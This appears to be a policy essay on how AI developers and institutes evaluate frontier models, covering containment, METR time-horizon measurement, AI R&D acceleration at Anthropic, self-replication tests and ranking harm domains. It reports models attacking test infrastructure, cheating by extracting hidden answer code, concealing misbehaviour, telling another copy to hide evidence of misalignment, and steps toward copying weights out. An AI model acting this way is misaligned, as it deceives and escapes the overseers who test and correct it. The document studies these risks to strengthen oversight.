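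The condition should cover screening too. All three of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges, the least resource-intensive tests in the sequence. A developer doesn't know how capable a new model is when running the first test, so it should start with containment strong enough for a model considerably more capable than the previous one.

Better behaviour by the models would also help. In an OpenAI test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but the earlier findings about models that recognise tests are a reason not to rely on it.

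Containment makes a deep evaluation slower and more expensive, and the escalation rule has to account for both, along with any damage the test itself might do. The added computing expense is modest: OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, or about $34 for a $168 run of Zero Energy. Delay is a much larger burden. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

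Outside evaluators are likely to find these requirements harder to meet than developers do. A small group that can't afford a hardened sandbox and live monitoring may have to stop running the tests it needs to check a company's claims. Developers could lend such groups a secure environment and let the evaluators choose the tasks and keep their own copy of the results.

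## Deeper testing for autonomy and automated AI research

Harm from autonomy and automated AI research can start inside the company that built the model, before anyone else has access to it, whereas evaluators in biology and cyber mostly want to know what an outsider could do with a model. An agent working unattended can damage the company's own systems, and a model that speeds up AI research leaves less time to test its successors.

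### Three separate concerns

OpenAI's governance framework puts these risks in one domain, loss of control. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by their autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorized action, and calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Evaluators can choose tests more easily if they separate three concerns.

| Concern | What could go wrong | Abilities to screen for |
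|---|---|---|
| Long unsupervised work | An agent does damage for hours or days before anyone looks | Finishing long tasks and recovering from mistakes without help |
| Automated AI research | Models improve faster than the developer can test and secure them | Writing training code, running experiments, choosing promising ideas |
| Acting against the developer's intent | A model sabotages work, evades monitoring or copies itself elsewhere | Hiding flaws in code, getting past monitors, self-replication |

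A model that needs guidance every hour can still speed up research a great deal, and a model that works alone for days may still do exactly as it is told. Sabotage requires both ability and inclination, so ability tests can rule it out only when the model fails them.

### Time horizon as a screening measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known screening measure for long unsupervised work. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

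METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of finishing a 2-hour task and a 33% chance of finishing a 16-hour one.

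An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

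In November 2025, the time horizon worked well as a screen. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That was in line with the trend, and METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI research or let a model spread copies of itself. It concluded that the new model was a low-risk step. If automating research requires projects that would take a person a month, or about 170 hours, even the top of METR's range, just under six hours, was far too short for the width of the range to affect the conclusion.

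### Where the measure runs out

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

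When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
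| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If the danger level were 170 hours, the first method would put Sol far below it and the last would put Sol well above it. A developer that uses the time horizon only to decide whether to test further should take the highest figure. OpenAI makes a similarly cautious choice when it counts refusals as correct answers.

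METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable fallback, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. If a contractor charges $150 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $24,000, and some of the people METR hires will fail the task. An evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to repair broken tasks and review suspicious runs by hand. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

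### Open-ended research tasks

One replacement is an open-ended task, on which a model can always do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human at smaller budgets but worse at larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

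The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%. The six expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

Models can't saturate a test like this as quickly as a set of puzzles, and it includes the cost of experiments, a large part of real research. But it covers one narrow problem that volunteers had already worked on many times. A model might do much better on a new problem with easy improvements left to find. METR's sample also left out Mythos and Astra, so its modest results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

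### Records of real use

A developer can also study what its models do for its own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses company records to do this. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

One measure compared a model's choice of next step with the researcher's in real research sessions. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points to 76% in May. The first result is more interesting because coding benchmarks barely test the ability to choose what to try next.

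Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a model writes it in seconds. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling.

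In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those trends predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor tidy tasks with clear answers.

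His point is a strong argument against treating a time horizon as a forecast of what a model can do in an office. It is weaker evidence that models have stopped improving, because staff tend to hand over harder work as their tools get better, which holds the success rate down even when models improve. Evaluators could correct for this by giving each new model the same sample of past assignments.

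### Staff surveys

Asking employees takes little effort, and the gains they report can be very large. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By October, in informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

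Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw those polls during its investigation of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence. This was because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of about two over the same period.

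METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion had problems with its sample size, framing and the detail of its questions. METR also had evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. A survey can still be useful if the developer repeats the same questions for every model, because a sudden jump in the answers is a reason to look at harder evidence.

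### Anthropic's research threshold

The most direct measure is the pace of progress. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

Doubling means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.

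Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it still found no sustained doubling. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

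That same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no staff time, staff could get through 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times, as much work as before. If Claude also helped them do the remaining 74% one and a half times as fast, the figure would be about 2. The index alone can't distinguish between these cases because it leaves out Claude's help on work that people lead. METR's sources at Anthropic said that such help was the main way AI contributed.

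More work also doesn't bring proportionally more progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the process into stages: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Gains can shrink at any stage. For example, researchers with twice as many ideas may have to wait for computers to test them.

Anthropic reported both September figures itself. It used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and it tracked progress with its own version of a public benchmark index. METR's investigation provided an outside check. METR's figure for the speed-up on that index was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models.

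METR estimated that, overall, the pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. On those figures, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

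The index has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drove the speed-up might help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

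A range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled, so the decision depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own rule. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10.

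The rule sensibly requires only an expected doubling, so it allows this. If Anthropic had waited until the whole range was above two, it would probably have had to train several more models first, each with more help from the previous one.

### Self-replication tests

A model that could copy itself to outside computers would be much harder to shut down. To copy itself, it would have to obtain its own weights (the files that contain the trained model), pay for or break into a computer, start a copy there and keep it running. Evaluators can test each step separately in a sealed environment.

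The UK's AI Security Institute found that success rates in its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that the tasks were simplified and run in a controlled setting, and that the results did not show that a model could replicate under real conditions. Outside the tests, compute providers check identities and payments, and developers guard their models' weights and would notice a large transfer.

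Success on separate steps also overstates a model's chance of completing all of them. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four steps and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. A high score on the separate steps therefore calls for a test of the complete sequence, with realistic security. A high score is more concerning if the model has access to its own weights through its daily work, because the hardest step may then be easy.

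These tests measure ability. None of them shows whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

### Testing before internal use

Release is a natural deadline for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since most potential attackers get access then. Tests for automated research and sabotage need to come earlier. Anthropic expects the risk from misaligned models to apply first to those in wide use at AI companies, because such a model could influence how the company trains its successors and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

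A lot of progress can happen before release. The fastest part of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from internal models, and Mowshowitz observes that anyone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

Company rules have been slow to reflect this. OpenAI's governance framework covers models deployed externally, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that involve getting around oversight. Its suite of automated tests comes before deployment. A company could comply fully with such a framework and still give a new model wide access to the company's code before fully testing it for other risks.

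Testing earlier is difficult in practice because the best evidence about automated research comes from company records, staff surveys and the measured pace of progress, none of which exists until people have used the model. Pace takes especially long to measure. The acceleration METR found began around October 2025, and Anthropic declared its threshold met 13 months later.

A developer can widen internal access to a new model in steps. It would first run automated research tasks and sabotage tests on the model in a sealed environment. If the model clearly exceeded its predecessor, a small group would use it with full logging and no access to training code or safety tests, while evaluators ran deeper tests and studied the logs. Otherwise, staff could use it under the existing controls. The drawback is the time this takes. Anthropic's recent models finished training roughly one to two months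 apart, so a two-week evaluation would take up a large part of the time before the next model, and a larger part if progress speeds up.

### What a model's inclinations add

METR focused its evaluation of Sol on the model's abilities because it thought limits on those abilities did more than good intentions to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. If a model can't carry out a serious act of sabotage, it matters less whether it would try. Anthropic's policy similarly allows the case for a model's safety to rely mainly on the model's limitations at first, but requires monitoring and evidence about its behavior once those limitations are gone.

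A model's inclinations become important when ability tests no longer rule out the danger. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR considered what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether their position in the company would let them. A developer can reduce agents' opportunity to do harm even when it can't measure their motives.

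When evaluators test a model's abilities, a failure proves more than a pass. The reverse is true of its inclinations, because catching a model misbehaving shows that the inclination exists, while a clean record proves little. If evaluators see no sabotage in 10,000 runs, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or up to 300 cases a day at a company that runs a million agent tasks daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work, and many models can tell the two apart.

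Besides cheating, Sol had concealed misbehavior, and incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR still found some reassurance, because the misconduct was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and the company had avoided training the model's written reasoning to look innocent. METR therefore thought that more serious plotting would probably have been detected too.

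METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer faults could equally mean that training had worked, and evaluators can't tell which from a test before release. They would need to know what the developer trained against, how well its monitors catch misconduct that staff plant on purpose, and whether the number of incidents fell before or after the model learned what the monitors look for.

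Developers should therefore respond to a bad result by testing more deeply at a lower level of ability than they would otherwise require, but they should never cancel a test triggered by an ability score because of a good result alone. Anthropic's policy gives another reason for caution once models reach the level of automated research. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and a model inclined to deceive could alter the evidence about itself.

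## Dividing limited effort among harm domains

When a model reaches the alert threshold in several harm domains at once, its developer may not have enough specialists to run every deep evaluation before release. Developers limit the work by choosing which domains to test and then ranking them.

### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a domain

OpenAI set out its rule for choosing domains in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It treats a domain as a Tracked Category, and measures it for every release the framework covers, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

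- **Plausible:** someone can describe how a frontier model would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the tools of about 2021 could not have produced the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
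- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

A harm that does not meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category. OpenAI studies such harms and works on tests for them, but does not commit to measuring them for every release.

| Harm | Status in April 2025 | Main reason |
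|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Tracked | Meets all five criteria |
| Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication | Research | Threat models are not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Full study requires classified information, and the physical barriers are high |
| Sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Research | Could weaken tests or safeguards |
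| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm |

The list may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to defend, because without it a team could spend its whole budget on dangers that nobody can connect to anything a model does. Its weakness is that it depends on what the company's staff and advisers can imagine.

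What counts as severe harm depends on the threshold a company sets, and OpenAI has set two. One is in the governance framework it wrote to meet California law and the EU Code of Practice, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses and also lists harmful manipulation as a domain. A threshold for single incidents leaves out harm that accumulates across many small ones. If a model helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $1 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

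The "net new" criterion excludes little, because a large drop in cost is enough to meet it. A campaign group in 2021 could in theory have hired skilled debaters to talk to every voter, but hardly any could have afforded it, so cheap mass persuasion by AI would count as new. Fixing the baseline at 2021 is sensible, because a baseline updated with every release would make each improvement look small.

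The last criterion is the most disputed. If a harm builds slowly and the developer can stop it, monitoring after release may be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but doubts that it covers persuasion, because people whom a model has persuaded may not want the effect undone. Reversibility is a better guide to when a developer should act than to whether a harm belongs on the list, and it would work better as one factor in a ranking.

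A harm also has to meet all five criteria, so assessors can easily exclude a qualifying harm by mistake. Suppose they judge each criterion correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. A harm that meets all five would then pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Harms that are hard to measure

The main objection to the measurability criterion is that it leaves out the harms evaluators understand least. A company that does not track a harm has less reason to build a test for it, and without a test the harm stays untracked. Mowshowitz thinks that defending only against threats the company can describe in detail is doomed to fail. He adds that the first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", while the newer version relies on OpenAI to revise the framework once a new danger becomes known.

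OpenAI could reply that a test with no established link to a harm can't tell a developer what to do. A low score would give false reassurance, and nobody would know how to interpret a high one. OpenAI can also point to its Research Categories, under which it continues some work on harms it cannot yet test for.

If a poorly understood harm is hard to measure, that is a good reason not to set an alert threshold for it, but a weak reason to wait for someone else to make it measurable, because measurability depends partly on how much effort people have put into measuring. Soon after OpenAI judged the threat models for autonomous replication too immature for tracking, Mowshowitz pointed to a report on RepliBench, a new benchmark for that ability.

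The criterion also poorly explains OpenAI's own list, which tracks AI self-improvement but has dropped persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured AI's lead over elite debaters at 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). When METR tried to measure how much AI progress had sped up at Anthropic, its plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times.

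Measurability would be more useful for deciding what kind of work to do. If a severe harm has a good test, the developer should run it on each new model. If not, the developer should pay someone to build one and set a date for reviewing the result.

### Ranking the domains that remain

Developers can rank domains by severity, likelihood, nearness to the capability threshold, uncertainty, irreversibility, cost and whether the result would change a decision. These factors overlap, so adding up a score for each one would count some of them twice. They fit more naturally into three numbers:

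priority = d × L ÷ C

Here d is the chance that a deep evaluation would change what the developer does, L is the loss that the change would avoid, and C is the expert time the evaluation takes. This resembles the earlier inequality for deciding whether to escalate, but a ranking requires only the relative sizes of the losses, so making every L ten times larger would not change the order.

The chance that a test changes a decision, d, depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how uncertain the evaluators are about its position. A test of a model far below the threshold will almost certainly confirm that it is safe. A test of a model clearly above it is just as unlikely to change anything, because the developer should already have safeguards in place. Testing is most useful when the evaluators can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The developer must also be willing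 to act on the result, since otherwise d is zero.

In August 2026, further cyber tests could still have shown whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Once OpenAI had placed it at that level in September, testing the safeguards mattered much more than testing the same ability again. The company's recent outside reviews have shifted toward safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models.

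Severity, likelihood and irreversibility determine L. Irreversibility matters most for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them once people have downloaded copies. As an invented example, suppose the developer of a hosted model would notice misuse and withdraw the model in time to prevent 70% of the expected loss. A test before release could then prevent at most the other 30%. If the developer had published the weights instead, the test could prevent the whole loss, so L would be more than three times as large. Testing also costs more when the weights will be published, because evaluators need to fine-tune the model as an attacker could.

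The Frontier Model Forum cautions that the ability to withdraw a model helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. Withdrawal does little against severe harm that comes without warning, such as an engineered pandemic, even if only the developer can run the model.

### Which tests can wait until release

The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can test for it close to release. They have to test for autonomy before using the model internally, and they cannot leave tests for deception until close to release either, because a deceptive model could undermine the other evaluations.

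The Forum also includes abilities that would be especially dangerous if used by a sophisticated adversary, who might steal the weights during training. One domain can therefore have two testing deadlines. In biology, a developer could leave a trial with novices until shortly before launch, but it should find out much earlier whether the model helps experts design new weapons. In cyber, the risk that a capable model may break out of the test environment is another reason the developer needs early results.

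Different deadlines make the tests easier to schedule. A company could run its autonomy tests as soon as it had a usable model, then start the novice trial when they finished. But if a test is left until the last weeks before launch, a bad result leaves little time to build safeguards, and managers will be under pressure to go ahead anyway.

### An illustration with 25 expert-weeks

Suppose a developer has 25 weeks of expert time and is considering four deep evaluations that would take 50 weeks in total. All the figures are invented. The loss weights represent only how bad the developer thinks each harm would be compared with the others.

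| Evaluation | Chance of changing the decision | Loss weight | Expert-weeks | Value | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cyber | 30% | 30 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 200 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Manipulation | 20% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The value of testing a domain is the chance multiplied by the loss weight. Testing cyber and autonomy takes exactly 25 weeks and has a total value of 19. Testing biology and manipulation also takes 25 weeks, but its total value is only 11. No other combination that fits the available time has a value above 11, so the developer should test cyber and autonomy.

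Suppose a colleague thinks a pandemic would be twice as bad as the table assumes. Biology's value rises to 20, and biology plus manipulation beats cyber plus autonomy by 21 to 19. Manipulation's own value hasn't changed, and it is in the better plan only because it fits into the five weeks left over.

The choice switches once biology's loss weight passes 180. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much, since nobody has a reliable way to compare a pandemic with a loss of control over AI systems. The estimate for autonomy matters less, because its chance of changing the decision could drop from 5% to just above 1% and cyber plus autonomy would still be the best plan. The developer should therefore spend its time debating biology's loss weight.

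Releasing a model openly would make misuse harder to stop in biology, cyber and manipulation alike, so it would not settle that argument. If the weights for those three domains doubled and autonomy's stayed the same, cyber plus autonomy would score higher, 28 to 22. Open release is a stronger reason to enlarge the whole testing budget than to shift it from one kind of misuse to another.

Small changes in the time an evaluation takes can also have large effects. If the autonomy evaluation needed 16 weeks instead of 15, the plan would no longer fit, and the best available value would drop from 19 to 11. The developer should then find the extra week, because it would add eight times as much value as the whole manipulation evaluation.

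The example's least realistic assumption is that all expert-weeks are interchangeable. A virologist can't do the work of a browser security specialist. In the short run, a developer can shift money, computing power and engineers between domains, but which specialists it can use depends on whom it hired or contracted months earlier. The calculation is therefore more useful for planning next year's team than for dividing the current team's time.

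### Why nuclear weapons come after biological ones

OpenAI tests biological abilities ahead of those related to other weapons in the same group. It ranks them above chemical abilities because a biological attack could do more harm. It ranks nuclear weapons lower because building a working bomb takes extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to obtain. It also says it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Anthropic's policy likewise has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no separate one for nuclear weapons.

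The physical barriers are the better argument. A model can't supply enriched uranium, so the main bottleneck would remain even if it could explain every procedure. In the terms used above, a nuclear evaluation has a very large L and a very small d. Mowshowitz, who objected to several of OpenAI's other changes, said he could accept this one.

When deep testing requires classified information, that is a reason for someone other than the developer to do it. OpenAI builds its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons, tests those refusals, and says it will consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk. A government laboratory with the right clearances could run a deep evaluation that the company can't, although the public would have to take the result on trust.

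The argument about materials is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and do not need fissile material. OpenAI prioritizes research on nuclear weapons because they could do far more damage. This is reasonable, but the company should not assume that what protects against a homemade nuclear bomb protects equally against a radiological one.

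### Manipulation and the 2026 persuasion study

OpenAI leaves manipulation largely to monitoring after release. It calls its approach to this domain exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it. The company argues that measures covering the whole system suit many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing a model before release.

The strongest evidence against giving manipulation a low priority comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat about a neutral subject.

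The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

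The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

These results make it hard to argue that evaluators can't measure persuasion or that AI adds nothing new. They do not show severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. An influence campaign would have to get people to start such conversations and keep reading, while competing with opponents who could use the same models.

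In the illustration, the weight for manipulation would have to rise from 5 to more than 45 before the best plan included that evaluation. The study may justify some increase, but it also makes a new test of persuasion less likely to change a decision. If leading models already beat world champions, their successors almost certainly will too, so the developer will learn little by confirming it each time.

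So OpenAI's practice is easier to defend than its decision to drop the category. The company can put less effort into measuring persuasion before each release if it shows that its monitoring works. It could have testers run simulated influence campaigns through its service, then publish the share that its monitors caught. It could also test whether limiting the length and speed of replies reduces persuasion in political conversations, as the experiment suggests it would.

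Monitoring can't protect anyone from a model whose weights are public, because people can run it on their own computers. A developer that publishes weights therefore has more reason to test persuasion before release.

Persuasion also matters for loss of control because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, a misaligned system could use it to influence its auditors. Evaluators could test for this with little extra effort during an autonomy evaluation by checking whether a model can persuade a human reviewer to approve something the reviewer should reject.

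### How public institutes choose

Government institutes have to choose models as well as domains. The UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk of having harmful abilities, using training compute and expected accessibility as proxies, and planned to replace these with more rigorous estimates. AISI later said it focused on the frontier models people are most likely to use in high-stakes settings, along with open models where relevant.

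In choosing its early domains, the AI Safety Institute concentrated on significant and plausible risks for which it or a partner had the right expertise. In February 2024 it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, and its agenda covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. An even split would have left six researchers for each area, with biology, chemistry and cyber sharing the misuse group. By the Seoul summit that May, it had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Its April 2024 tests covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy, but not societal impacts.

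Choosing domains based on which experts are already available is practical but risky, because an institute with no specialists in a subject may never learn that it needs them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since broadened its list, and *Our Research Agenda* names six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also considers whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on the solution.

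Unlike OpenAI, AISI does not require the harms it studies to be measurable or irreversible. Two of its domains, criminal misuse and human influence, cover harms that OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves to other policies. Several researchers on the persuasion study work at AISI, so the best evidence about persuasion came partly from a public institute that continued to study it after OpenAI had dropped it. Companies can focus on fewer domains if a public body covers the rest, but only if that body can test their models and its findings affect what they do.

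The US institute has a narrower remit. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, and that September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The center can therefore test a model because of its country of origin, even when other models are more capable. Focusing on demonstrable risks raises the same difficulty as focusing on measurable ones, because an institute that studies only demonstrable risks depends on others to demonstrate new ones.

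### Whether to hold back a reserve

A developer can put all its effort into the domains it has ranked highest, or reserve some for harms it hasn't ranked. Concentrating on the top domains works best if the ranking is right, but the ranking can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. OpenAI expects further improvements in perplexity to bring new abilities, though it doesn't know what they will be.

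How much value a developer loses by keeping a reserve depends on how it sets the time aside. In the illustration, holding back 5 of the 25 weeks would rule out testing both cyber and autonomy and reduce the value from 19 points to 11. Doing this for four models in a row would free 20 weeks but lose 32 of the 76 points. It would be better to skip the autonomy evaluation once, for the model that differs least from its predecessor, which would free 15 weeks and lose only 10 points.

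Those 15 weeks would be justified if they had a 5% chance of revealing a problem with a loss weight of 200. The main argument against a reserve is that nobody knows whether they have that chance. Staff without a threat model may also end up working on whatever interests them. The reserve therefore needs definite tasks, such as letting experts from several fields probe a model without a fixed list of harms, reviewing incidents that fit no existing domain, or building a first test for something too poorly understood to track.

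Reserving a small share of testing effort for neglected harms seems worthwhile. The top-ranked domains already get the most attention from other companies and institutes, so another week of testing them is likely to add less than the first serious look at a neglected harm.

### Getting more from the same effort

A developer can save effort by using one test for several domains. General benchmarks are already used this way for screening, though they predict scores in a dangerous domain well only when the two sets of scores are closely correlated and the model is far from the threshold. AISI suggests that evaluators test when a model beats the previous best results on general benchmarks, and again after large changes to a system, such as new tools or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In its early approach, the institute also used broad, shallow question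 sets to choose which abilities its red-teamers should probe.

Deep evaluations can overlap too. OpenAI points out that a model with strong cyber abilities that can also work unaided for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, making every other risk harder to track. A cyber evaluation therefore also gives information about loss of control, and the weight of 30 in the illustration may be too low.

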